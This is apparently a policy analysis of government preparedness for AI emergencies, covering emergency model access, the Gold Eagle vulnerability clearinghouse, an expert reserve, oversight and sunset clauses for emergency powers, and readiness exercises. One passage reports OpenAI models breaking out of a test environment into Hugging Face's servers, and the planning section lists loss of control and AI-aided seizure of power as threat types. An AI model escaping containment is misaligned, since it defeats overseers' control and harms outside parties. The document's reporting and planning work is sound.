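Moral hazard should be modest. A utility that expects early warning of flaws might put off routine maintenance, but early access helps only if the utility can install a fix. The bigger worry, as with government-organised rescues, is that developers may feel freer to launch. Making developers pay for the defenders' use of the model, as Anthropic did for Glasswing, would discourage that. But it would also give developers a reason to lobby for a late trigger, as the bond investors had, so the government should set the trigger itself.

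### Computing power and money for repairs

Scarce computing power reportedly slowed the wider rollout of Mythos, so permission to use a model is not enough without the computing power to run it. Rosen and Covino want the Department of Energy to buy dedicated computing power for running models, and to negotiate access to the best ones for security research in government facilities. In June the president ordered a plan, due within 90 days, to give national security agencies enough advanced computing, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The plan does not cover hospitals or power companies.

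A retainer could be much cheaper for a government than renting AI chips all year. Suppose it wants 5,000 chips for four weeks a year, at a day's notice, and each chip rents for $2 an hour. Renting them all year would cost about $88 million. Under a retainer, a cloud company could rent the chips at a 20 percent discount to customers who accept that they may lose them at a day's notice. The government would pay about $16 million to cover the discount and $7 million for its four weeks of use, or $23 million in total. These prices are invented, and the saving would disappear if customers refused to be interrupted. The arrangement also requires a firm right to the chips, because other buyers will want them in an emergency too.

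Money for repairs is the least developed part. The June order told the White House budget office to look for existing grant money for people developing AI tools that detect vulnerabilities. But the Glasswing partners found flaws faster than they could verify and patch them, so more detection would add to the backlog. *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) proposes a one-time $500 million programme of matching credits for using frontier models to find and mitigate flaws in critical or widely used systems, which is closer to the need. Matching stretches public money and deters frivolous claims, but it would poorly suit volunteers who maintain free software, who have nothing to match it with. Because the programme is a one-off, Congress would have to approve a new one for the next model.

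### The clearinghouse: Gold Eagle

The White House (2026) launched the clearinghouse for software flaws on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, 12 days after the deadline in the June order. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it with companies that volunteer. It collects, checks and ranks reports of flaws, especially the many that AI models now find, and tries to stop several teams from scanning the same software.

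Gold Eagle started quickly because much of what it needed already existed. It passes selected reports to VINCE, a platform where people who find flaws have worked with the companies that must fix them since 2020, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A Carnegie Mellon University centre that has coordinated such disclosures since 1988 runs VINCE. In August, CISA and the Treasury released software to screen and organise the incoming reports, according to Jamison's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026).

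It is less clear why a company would use Gold Eagle. It cannot order anyone to fix a flaw, and at the launch the administration had not explained which agency ran it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). A cybersecurity lawyer warned that a bank reporting its flaws could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). A similar stigma kept countries away from the IMF, since asking for help creates a record of weakness.

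The main legal protection is the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which can shield companies from liability and public records requests when they share information about threats with the government. The law lapsed in September 2025, and Congress revived it through a series of short extensions. When Gold Eagle opened, the latest extension had only 11 weeks left, expiring on 30 September 2026. A company deciding whether to disclose an unpatched flaw needs protection for longer than that, because the flaw might take months to fix. K&L Gates also warned companies not to assume that the law covers reports sent through a university's platform.

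Former officials broadly support the idea. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer at CISA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring 'Machine Speed' to Cyber Defense* that shared information would help small operators in particular. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, wanted amendments to protect companies that report their own problems. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first. Companies can also choose among the state and private schemes that have started alongside Gold Eagle, and may report the same flaw to several or to none.

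Gold Eagle can improve the order in which companies make repairs, but it does not provide engineers or money to make them. A large bank may find it harder to decide the order than to make the repairs, but a small hospital probably needs an engineer.

### The reserve of experts

The national security memorandum of June 2026 also outlined an AI National Security Strategic Reserve, a pool of AI experts from outside government who could help federal agencies "as needed". Scott Kupor's federal personnel office had 120 days, until early October, to "initiate efforts to establish" it with Homeland Security. That wording let Kupor meet the deadline without recruiting anyone, and the memorandum set no size, budget or rule for calling members up. The reserve does not seem to have launched publicly since. If it is established, Kupor's office would have something useful to contribute in an AI emergency.

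Vetting is the hard part. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and access to the most sensitive intelligence can take six months to more than a year, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025). Non-citizens, who make up a significant share of AI experts in the United States, generally cannot get a clearance. Rules on past drug use exclude or discourage others, and conflict-of-interest rules are a major barrier for people from private companies. The Small Wars Journal (2026) calls the reserve "novel and untested" and also cites intellectual property disputes and competition from private salaries as obstacles.

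The Institute for Law & AI proposes clearing people in advance and signing "zero-hour" contracts, which cost little until the government activates them. Rosen and Covino would appoint members as special government employees, a legal category for part-time advisers, and add a council with authority to call on them once an incident passed a defined level of severity. Either plan would move the slowest step to before the emergency, as prequalification does for a credit line.

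An activation rule also needs the employer's consent. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic may be most useful to the government in the same week that the company needs all its engineers. Conflicts of interest are as much of a problem in the reserve as on an emergency committee, so the reserve might use company staff only for repairs and leave assessment to members from universities and smaller security firms. However, fewer of those members have worked on the latest models.

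### What no facility can deliver quickly

Unlike physical goods, which have to be manufactured, a software fix can be copied at almost no cost once it is written. Money and people arranged in advance can therefore protect a great many systems within days, at least where the owners install the fix.

| Resource | Arranged beforehand | Not arranged |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | Hours | More than three months, in the Fed's case |
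| Computing power | About a day | Weeks, if anyone has some to spare |
| Experts with clearances | Days | Several months to over a year |
| Protective equipment | Days, from a stockpile | Months |
| Vaccine for a new virus | No stockpile can exist | About 11 months at best so far |

Britain approved the first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine on 2 December 2020, almost 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. That speed depended on years of earlier research on coronaviruses and on governments paying for factories before they knew whether the vaccines worked. Many poorer countries then waited well into 2021 for doses, even when they had money, because richer countries had already bought the early production. Supply shortages also limited what the pandemic bonds could buy. A payout in February 2020 would have bought more masks than one in late April, when countries were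 bidding for the same supply.

Stockpiles work if somebody maintains them. The United States handed out about 85 million high-grade masks from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and largely failed to replace them. In March 2020 health officials estimated that the country had about 1 percent of the 3.5 billion masks it would need in a severe year-long pandemic.

A government can also pay to keep a factory ready, which is the closest equivalent to a credit line for vaccines. The US government had been paying Emergent BioSolutions to keep a plant in Baltimore ready since 2012. When the plant had to produce COVID-19 vaccines in bulk, workers contaminated one company's product with another's and ruined about 15 million doses. A factory held in reserve needs regular production to keep its staff competent.

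To prepare for an AI model that could help someone make a pathogen, a government has to spend most of the money before it knows which model or pathogen will pose the threat. That favours defences that work against almost any airborne disease. Reusable respirators, for example, last for years in storage, and a health worker can keep using the same one by replacing its filters.

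## Keeping emergency decisions accountable and ending them

Emergency powers free officials from some of the usual checks, such as public consultation on a new rule or a vote on new spending. Lawmakers can replace these with other checks.

A law can specify before an emergency who acts, what triggers their powers and which measures they permit. During the emergency, it can require a named person to decide, give reasons and inform the legislature, and let courts hear complaints. Afterwards, auditors can examine the spending, an inquiry can assess whether the decisions were right, and the powers can expire. The Federal Reserve's emergency lending has had most of these checks since 2010, while the June 2026 ban on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had very few.

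| Check | Emergency lending since 2010 | The June 2026 ban |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger and permitted measures | Written into the statute | Officials' judgement, under export rules written for other purposes |
| Who decides | The Fed's board, with the Treasury Secretary's approval | Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter |
| Reasons | A report to Congress within seven days, then updates every 30 days | No details in the letter |
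| Audit | Congress's auditor may examine each programme | None announced |
| End | When the emergency passes | No date set |

Six days after the ban, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, what would persuade him to lift the controls, and who in the administration could restore access. Written rules would have settled most of these questions beforehand.

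A court would have been a poor substitute, because the export control law of 2018 exempts most Commerce decisions from the statute normally used to challenge federal agencies. A company therefore has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or went outside its powers altogether.

### Making each renewal harder

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Yale law professor Bruce Ackerman proposed a way to stop emergency powers from becoming permanent (*The Emergency Constitution*, 2004). The executive could act alone for a week, or two if the legislature was not sitting. The emergency would then lapse unless the legislature voted by majority to continue it for two or three months. The next two-month extension would need 60 percent of the vote, the one after that 70 percent, and every later one 80 percent.

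Ackerman expects this "supermajoritarian escalator" to influence behaviour well before the last vote. A president who will soon need the opposition's support has a reason to use the powers sparingly. Legislators who dislike the emergency can vote for it while the public is frightened and against it later. The opposition would also chair the oversight committees and hold most of their seats, with immediate access to every document. It would lead an inquiry that had to report publicly within a year. In The American Prospect, Ackerman wrote that he was not attached to the exact numbers.

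Cole (2004), in *The Priority of Morality*, objected to Ackerman's willingness to allow detention without the usual evidence. Tribe and Gudridge (2004), in *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, rejected a separate constitutional regime for emergencies. These objections matter less for AI, where the usual measure would be an order to delay or withdraw a product.

France's recent history suggests a more practical problem, which is that a new attack can renew support for an emergency that was about to end. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, the National Assembly voted 551 to 6 to extend a state of emergency. President François Hollande announced on 14 July 2016 that it would end that month, and hours later an attacker drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. The Assembly then voted 489 to 26 for another extension, and that 95 percent majority would have met Ackerman's highest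 threshold. The emergency lasted almost two years.

Ackerman conceded that repeated, devastating attacks could keep an emergency going. AI might produce a milder version of this, because companies release strong new models every few weeks, and each release could give officials a new reason to renew the emergency.

### Emergency powers in ordinary law

France's emergency ended on 1 November 2017, just after Parliament had moved several of the emergency powers into an ordinary anti-terrorism law. In *The Law of the Exception*, Ferejohn and Pasquino (2004) observed that modern democracies seldom invoke the emergency clauses in their constitutions, and instead pass ordinary statutes that give the executive special powers for a time. This lets the legislature keep legislating and the courts keep judging, but an ordinary statute can stay in force long after the crisis that produced it.

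Section 215 of the USA Patriot Act, which Congress passed six weeks after the September 11 attacks, is a good test. It let investigators demand business records and was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress extended it repeatedly. From 2006, a secret court let the NSA use it to collect records of a large share of Americans' phone calls. Few people outside the government knew this when Congress renewed the section in 2010 and 2011. Edward Snowden's leak revealed the programme in 2013. An official oversight board then found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. Congress banned the bulk collection in 2015 and let the section lapse in 2020.

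The expiry date eventually worked, but only once legislators and the public knew what they were renewing. A similar problem could arise with AI if Congress wrote the government's testing framework into law without publishing the rules officials had been using to run it.

### Which powers tend to stay

International bodies rarely have emergency clauses. Kreuder-Sonnen (2019), in *International authority and the emergency problematique*, describes how the UN Security Council, WHO and the European Union have instead stretched their powers during crises. *International Organizations' Emergency Powers*, an E-International Relations essay about Kreuder-Sonnen's book on the subject, examines why they keep some of these powers and give up others.

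After September 2001 the Security Council began imposing permanent legal duties on every country, and also blacklisted terrorism suspects, who had no way to appeal. The United States and most other permanent members wanted to keep both practices. The law-making survived, but the blacklist changed because in 2008 the European Union's top court struck down measures that enforced it, and the Council gradually gave suspects better protection.

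Kreuder-Sonnen attributes the difference to how convincing each side's arguments sounded. A body can defend an emergency power while people still see the crisis as severe and the measure doesn't obviously violate individuals' rights. By the late 2000s the fear of terrorism had faded, and punishing people without a hearing was hard to defend. WHO fits the pattern too. Governments wrote many of the powers it had improvised during the 2003 SARS outbreak into the International Health Regulations, but restricted its authority after the mild influenza pandemic of 2009.

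COVID-19 came after the book's cases and supports the theory only weakly. The crisis was severe and WHO's advice bound nobody, so under the theory governments should have been willing to give it more power. They added only the "pandemic emergency" level, and the United States left WHO in January 2026. An earlier paper by Hanrieder and Kreuder-Sonnen, *WHO decides on the exception?*, warned of an "emergency trap", in which having emergency powers makes it easier and more tempting to declare further emergencies. WHO doesn't seem to have fallen into this trap, having made nine declarations in 17 years.

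The American response to Mythos followed a similar course. The June ban affected hundreds of millions of users, rested on disputed evidence, and ended after 18 days. The voluntary testing scheme inconveniences a handful of companies and is still running. The ban's wide reach may explain why it ended, but bargaining may explain it equally well, since Anthropic made concessions. Either way, the less disruptive measure lasted longer, so expiry dates may be most useful for measures that nobody is likely to campaign against.

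### Audits and inquiries

On 20 September 2008 the US Treasury sent Congress a three-page draft law asking for $700 billion to rescue the banks. Under the draft, the Treasury's decisions "may not be reviewed by any court of law or any administrative agency". Thirteen days later Congress passed a much longer law that created the Troubled Asset Relief Program and provided for a special inspector general, an oversight panel, and regular reports from the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

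The inspector general, Neil Barofsky, took office in December, after the largest banks had received their money. His best-known audit, in November 2009, concerned the New York Fed's rescue of the insurer AIG. AIG's trading partners had received full value for contracts worth about $62 billion. The New York Fed had asked eight of them to accept less, but it quickly gave up when only UBS was open to a cut, of 2 percent. The audit could not recover the money, but Congress learned from it how weakly officials had bargained.

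Fraud investigations produced more tangible results. By the time the inspector general's office closed in March 2024, its cases had recovered more than $11 billion and led to prison sentences for about 300 people. The office ran many of these cases jointly with the Justice Department.

Congress also ordered a one-time GAO audit of the Fed's crisis lending. The auditors reported in 2011 that emergency loans had peaked at more than $1 trillion. They found no serious accounting failures, but they criticised the Fed's conflict-of-interest rules and its award of large contracts without competition. Publishing the audit also caused confusion, because one table counted an overnight loan as new each time a bank renewed it, and politicians quoted the resulting $16 trillion total as the size of the rescue.

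The Fed had resisted naming its borrowers, arguing that this could frighten their customers. The news agency Bloomberg sued under the Freedom of Information Act in 2008, and in March 2011 it got records of the Fed's regular lending to banks. No run followed, though by then the crisis was over. The rule Congress adopted in 2010 is a sensible compromise. The Fed must give the names to Congress within a week, may ask that only the committees' leaders see them, and must publish them a year after the programme closes.

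Global health has had many inquiries, but governments have been slow to act on them. The committee that reviewed the 2009 influenza response recommended in 2011 that WHO set up a $100 million emergency fund. WHO created one in 2015, after Ebola had killed thousands of people in West Africa. In May 2021 an independent panel found that WHO's experts could have recommended declaring the COVID-19 emergency at their first meeting, on 22 January 2020. The changes to the regulations that followed took effect in September 2025, more than four years later. A law could shorten this delay by requiring the government to accept or reject each recommendation by a set date and give its reasons.

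Auditors also need protection from the people they audit. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general at once. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors. An inspector for AI emergencies would be more secure in the GAO, whose head answers to Congress and serves a 15-year term.

### The unpublished framework

The testing framework that officials finished on 31 July 2026 has had no such scrutiny. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. Its *Complaint* (2026) argues that Congress cannot oversee a programme whose terms it has not seen, and that companies left out cannot find out why. In September the government handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that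 they revealed the framework only "very partly". The two sides then agreed on a narrower request.

On 30 October the government refused that request too, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. According to the government's letter, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the 60 withheld pages were the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that discusses legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies naming "trusted partners" who could use a model early.

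Officials have serious arguments for some of this secrecy. The partners' names came from companies' confidential customer lists, and a published list would show attackers which organisations held a powerful hacking tool. Government lawyers give franker advice when they expect it to stay private. Officials have also said that the document is still evolving.

These arguments are weakest for the framework itself. In its letter, the government warns that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", a phrase used for classified information. Yet in August, according to The Next Web, a White House official told reporters that the framework was unclassified but that this "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The two statements may be compatible, because an agency can, under strict conditions, classify a document after someone requests it, but a judge should ask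 whether they are. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026) quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, who accepts that the benchmark may need to be secret but sees "no good reason to hide how the program works".

Secrecy also makes the framework less effective. Unbriefed companies may decline to take part because they know too little about it, according to Semafor. People familiar with the text told Axios that it excluded open models and applied to closed ones with "state-of-the-art" abilities, without clearly defining the term. Critics would probably have objected to both choices if the White House had published a draft. The Daily Signal reported a day later that officials were considering adding open models.

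The Commerce Department's testing centre stopped publishing its model reviews because officials told it to pause them while they implemented the June executive order, according to Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal. The pause removed outsiders' only regular source of information on how the government judged models.

The government also said little about why it lifted the June ban. Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although the government says it does not license models. Fox Business could not tell which changes had persuaded them. Part of the explanation became public because Reuters saw Lutnick's letter, which, according to DW, listed commitments Anthropic had made, including to look for security problems and deal with them. Without published reasons, officials cannot easily rebut suspicions about their motives. Transformer's *Washington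 made a frontier AI model disappear* raised the possibility that the ban was an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

A company under similar pressure disclosed far more. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page account, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own analysis based on about 1,300 transcripts, according to Protect Democracy. OpenAI chose the reviewers and had an interest in reassuring its customers, but the public had a detailed explanation of the incident within about six weeks.

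The case for secrecy is much stronger for December's cryptography findings, and Anthropic and OpenAI were right to withhold their methods. But the government could still publish the procedure for deciding when to release the details. It did this in 2017 for software flaws that its agencies discover and might want to keep for spying. Under the rules the White House published, several agencies decide together whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw, and each year they must reconsider any flaw they have kept secret. Officials later reported to Congress that they had disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year. Similar rules for AI discoveries could require the developer to give the congressional intelligence committees the date and details of each discovery, so that someone outside the executive branch could check whether the company had reported it promptly.

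### Whether accountability slows a response

A check slows an emergency response only if officials must satisfy it before they act. Rules written before the emergency and audits done after the response add no delay.

In March 2020 the Fed announced six emergency lending programmes in a week and had to report to Congress on each within seven days. It had the same duty after its weekend rescue of bank depositors in 2023. WHO Director-General Tedros declared the Ebola emergency of May 2026 two days before the expert committee met to review it.

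Approval in advance can be slow, as the 2008 US financial rescue showed. The House rejected the first bill on 29 September, and shares suffered what was then their largest one-day fall in points. Congress passed a revised bill four days later. The Treasury then took 25 days to pay the first banks, nearly twice as long as Congress had spent on the law. Debate about oversight probably accounted for little of the total delay.

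*The Bound Executive* (2021) found that courts, legislatures and regional governments in many countries continued to constrain national leaders during the pandemic in 2020. Many theorists hold, by contrast, that only an unchecked executive can move fast enough in a crisis. Griglio (2020), in *Governments as Covid-19 Lawmakers in France, Italy and Spain*, describes governments that often sidelined their parliaments. *The political constitution of emergency powers* (2008) finds that political controls, such as those exercised by legislatures, can sometimes take effect sooner than legal controls exercised by judges.

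Review after the fact can also become a formality. Ministers imposed England's first national lockdown rules on 26 March 2020 without a vote, and the House of Commons approved them on 4 May, more than five weeks later. This let ministers act quickly but gave MPs little chance to change the rules. For a shutdown order to an AI company, a review deadline of days would be more suitable, and the most useful requirement would be for the government to send the company the evidence with the order. On 12 June, Commerce would have had to attach the Amazon report, or a summary of it, to its letter.

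### Sunset clauses and endless emergencies

A sunset clause ends a power on a set date unless somebody renews it. The US Treasury lost its authority to make new commitments under the 2008 bank rescue on 3 October 2010, and it spent the following years selling what it had bought. Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 required MPs to vote every six months on keeping its temporary powers, most of which expired after two years. Prosecutors reviewed the criminal charges under the Act's powers over infectious people and found that every one had been brought wrongly, which is a good reason not to keep such powers longer than necessary.

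America's general law on emergencies has worked out very differently. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 ends each emergency after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents routinely do. The emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 has outlasted seven later presidencies. Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote of both houses. A 1983 Supreme Court ruling made that method unconstitutional, so Congress replaced it with a resolution that the president can veto.

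The effect is roughly the opposite of Ackerman's proposal. The table assumes a chamber of 100 members who all vote.

| Rule | If the legislature does nothing | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ackerman, first vote | The emergency ends | 51 to continue it |
| Ackerman, fourth vote onwards | The emergency ends | 80 to continue it, so 21 opponents can end it |
| National Emergencies Act today | The president can renew it every year | 67 to end it over a veto, so 34 supporters can keep it |

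In 2019 the House voted 245 to 182, and the Senate 59 to 41, to end the emergency Trump had declared at the Mexican border. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the emergency lasted until the next president took office. Under Ackerman's rule, the emergency would have ended at the first vote.

A sunset clause can also leave a gap that emergency powers then fill. When the old export control law expired in 2001, presidents kept its regulations in force under an emergency that they renewed every year until Congress passed a replacement in 2018. The Commerce Department used an updated version of those regulations against Anthropic.

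Sunset clauses are a poor fit for legal protections that people rely on when they cooperate with the government. Congress has kept the information-sharing law behind the Gold Eagle clearinghouse in force through short extensions, and at the clearinghouse's launch a senior official admitted that without renewal it would be "fundamentally challenged", as Protect Democracy notes. For AI, it would make more sense to put short expiry dates on orders that restrict companies and long ones on protections for companies that report.

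Renewal rules also need to stop officials from evading time limits by reissuing expired measures. Italian emergency decrees retroactively lose effect if parliament does not convert them into law within 60 days. For years, governments reissued lapsed decrees, until the Constitutional Court banned the practice in 1996.

Ackerman's rising majorities would be clumsy for an order against one company's model. Legislators would struggle to find time for a vote every few weeks, and the company and its rivals would lobby them each time. A simpler arrangement would require a more independent decision-maker at each renewal. The Commerce Secretary might order a two-week hold, a panel outside the department might extend it by a month on written evidence, and only a court could extend it further. No new order could be issued on the same facts. Under those rules, the June ban would have lapsed on 26 June,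 four days before Lutnick withdrew it, unless the panel had found the Amazon report convincing.

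## Keeping a response body ready between emergencies

An emergency order should lapse once the danger has passed, but the people who would advise on the next one have to stay, and keep their skills, through months or years without an emergency.

Few institutions are good at staying ready between emergencies. In a quiet year, a finance minister can cut a response team without anyone noticing until the next emergency. Experienced staff leave for better pay, and plans go out of date. Managers with no emergency to handle take on other tasks to justify the team's budget, so the team gets good at those tasks instead of emergency response. Officials also work daily with the companies they may have to confront, and some hope to work for them later.

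Staff turnover alone can do a lot of damage. Suppose a team stays the same size and a random share *t* of its members leaves each year. The share of the present team that was already there *n* years ago is

(1 − t)ⁿ

At 30 percent annual turnover, 49 percent of the team remains after two years and 34 percent after three. If the team last practised three years ago, about two-thirds of its current members have never practised with it.

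### Panic and neglect

In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an expert group that WHO and the World Bank had set up a year earlier, warned of a "cycle of panic and neglect", in which governments spend heavily while an outbreak frightens people and stop when it ends.

The United States has let its capacity to respond to health emergencies weaken between crises. Federal grants for state and local health emergency work fell from about $940 million in 2003 to $675 million in 2020, not adjusted for inflation. The White House created a global health security team after the West African Ebola epidemic and merged it into other offices in 2018. Congress created a new pandemic office in 2022, but it had almost no staff by mid-2025.

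Britain kept its pandemic plan but stopped working on it. The official COVID-19 inquiry found in 2024 that the government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011 and dealt with influenza.

### Did prepared countries do better?

In October 2019, just before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit published the first Global Health Security Index. The index gave 195 countries scores out of 100 for their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first with 83.5 and Britain second with 77.9.

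*The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the index scores of 36 mostly rich countries with how they were doing in the pandemic by 15 May 2020. It ranked each country on cases, deaths, tests and recoveries, then averaged the four ranks. New Zealand, 35th in the world on the index, came first, and the Netherlands, third in the world on the index, came last. The United States came 32nd and Britain 35th.

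The comparison was early and crude. Some governments barely counted recoveries, so Britain's recovery rate came out at 0.45 percent. New Zealand's was an impossible 124 percent. When Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, followed the larger EU countries and Britain for longer, the correlation between index score and death rate went from 0.52 early in the pandemic, when higher-scoring countries had higher death rates, to −0.55 by July 2021.

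The most thorough defence of the index is *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, by Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023). They used excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number normally expected, because governments with weak health systems miss many COVID-19 deaths. They also adjusted for age, since rich countries have more old people. Across 183 countries, the correlation between index scores and excess deaths was 0.11 before the age adjustment and −0.39 after it, so higher scores went with fewer deaths. But the result disappeared when they used excess death estimates from WHO or *The Economist*. CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths* noted that some of the team also worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative.

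*Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) offers the most convincing explanation. Across 59 countries, higher scores on the index went with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021, but the link was much weaker among rich countries alone and among emerging economies alone. The index seems to have measured mainly whether a country was rich and well run.

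Ledesma and colleagues' breakdown by item is consistent with this. Of the items they tested, government effectiveness had the strongest correlation with fewer deaths (−0.60). Having an emergency plan had a weaker correlation (−0.27), while exercising the plan (−0.12) and running an emergency operations centre (−0.03) had no statistically significant correlation.

That is a problem for anyone who wants to fund drills, though the index mostly records whether a country holds exercises, not how well officials perform in them. A government could earn the points with an exercise that nobody learned from. Similarly, we would learn little about which countries could handle a dangerous AI model by counting those with a testing institute.

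### The AI testers and the cyber agency

The AI institutes are too young to have been through a quiet decade, but American agencies lost capacity just as concern about AI was growing. CISA lost about a third of its staff during 2025, before Anthropic announced Mythos. In April, Axios reported that the administration had proposed more cuts for the following year and that its nominee to run the agency had been waiting more than a year for Senate confirmation. Jake Braun, a former deputy national cyber director, told Axios that meetings with industry are usually a waste of time without staff to follow up.

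These cuts arose from a political dispute rather than a lack of emergencies. Republicans had accused CISA of straying from protecting networks into policing what people said online about elections. Whether or not the accusation was fair, a broad mandate carries the risk that opponents of one small part of an agency's work will end up cutting all of it.

The American testing centre has had trouble keeping a leader. The administration hired one director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). Since then, the head of NIST, the centre's parent agency, has also served as its acting director.

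| | Britain's AI Security Institute | The US testing centre (CAISSI, formerly CAISI) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | About 30 |
| Leadership in 2026 | An interim director in May, two directors by November | One fired, one resigned, then an acting director |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |

The British figures are the AI Security Institute's own. DSIT, its parent department, says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models. That practice helped in April, when the institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). It was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model.

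The institute is likely to have high staff turnover. Only senior leaders can earn more than £145,000 a year, and many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". The leadership has also changed. *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is signed by Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, not by the interim director who spoke to the newspaper in May.

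The institute also depends on the goodwill of the companies it tests, and its access to new models broke off for 17 days this autumn, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. The risk of losing access gives it a reason to soften its public criticism. Nobody has produced evidence that it softens its findings, but it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders would struggle to tell. The rules on personal interests are stricter. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, before the company's value rose from about $4 billion to perhaps $900 billion. Few people would give up such a stake, which limits whom a government can recruit.

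### Exercises that somebody scores

South Korea's experience shows the value of exercises. After a MERS outbreak killed 38 people there in 2015, the government rewrote its rules so that laboratories could use new tests quickly in an emergency. On 17 December 2019, a month before the country's first COVID-19 case, health officials rehearsed a scenario in which a family returned from China with an unknown pneumonia, and worked out how to identify the pathogen and test for it.

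In October 2016 about 950 people in Britain took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of an influenza pandemic, which concluded that the country could not cope with a severe one. Officials drew 22 lessons from it but had fully acted on only eight by June 2020, partly because the government had moved staff to planning for a no-deal Brexit. The COVID-19 inquiry recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with published results. An AI institute with 30 percent turnover would need exercises more often, because many of its staff would leave within three years.

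American nuclear plants have the best scoring system to copy. Operators have 15 minutes to classify a simulated emergency and another 15 to notify state and local authorities. The regulator tracks how often they complete such tasks correctly and on time over two years, and inspects a plant more closely if the rate falls below 90 percent.

An AI exercise could use the five delays in the same way. A contractor might train a model in a dangerous skill and hand it to the testing centre without saying what the skill is. Observers would record how long the testers took to find it, how long officials took to get the right people on a call, and whether anyone on the call could lawfully act. The last question matters most, since the British authorities met every month before Northern Rock failed and still could not agree on who should make decisions.

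CISA ran two AI exercises in 2024. In June, more than 50 specialists from government and industry worked through a simulated AI security incident at a Microsoft office in Virginia, and in September another group in San Francisco worked through one in the financial sector. Officials mainly concluded that companies and agencies needed an agreed way to share information, and CISA published a playbook for doing so in January 2025. The playbook covered incidents in which something had gone wrong with an AI system, whereas Mythos, which arrived 15 months later, was a working model with alarming skills. CISA did not have access to it when it arrived.

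Open Forum's *Australia needs an AI crisis plan*, by Emily Grundy and Greg Sadler, makes a similar complaint about Australia. The country's cyber rules cover attacks on the "confidentiality, integrity or availability" of data, but not a chatbot that coaches someone through making a biological weapon. The article says China is the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. China added AI security to its emergency plan in February 2025, alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks, and has guidelines that grade incidents by severity. Besides a written plan, Grundy and Sadler want Australia to practise with AI companies and data centre operators, so that officials don't meet them for the first time during a crisis.

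### Planning around capabilities

Exercises test a plan against one scenario, which may be wrong. Capability-based planning starts from what a government must be able to do across many possible emergencies, without trying to predict which will come. Mengesha and colleagues adapted the method to AI in August 2026.

They began with four kinds of danger: cyberattacks, biological attacks, loss of control over an AI system, and AI helping someone seize power. For each, they chose three yes-or-no features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, and looked for scenarios matching each of the eight combinations. This stops planners from collecting only the scenarios they already worry about.

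They then described each capability as an action and a target, such as "contain" and "deployment". For every scenario, a rater asks whether the capability applies, whether a government could improvise it in time, and whether the response would fail without it. The rater then scores, from 1 to 3, how much the capability would help and how much harm it would do to others.

A government can rank the results by its own priorities. A cautious one might look for capabilities that help in many scenarios and rarely do harm. Another might count only those that change the course of a crisis. The abilities to mobilize institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under nearly every rule, so a government could start building them before settling its attitude to risk.

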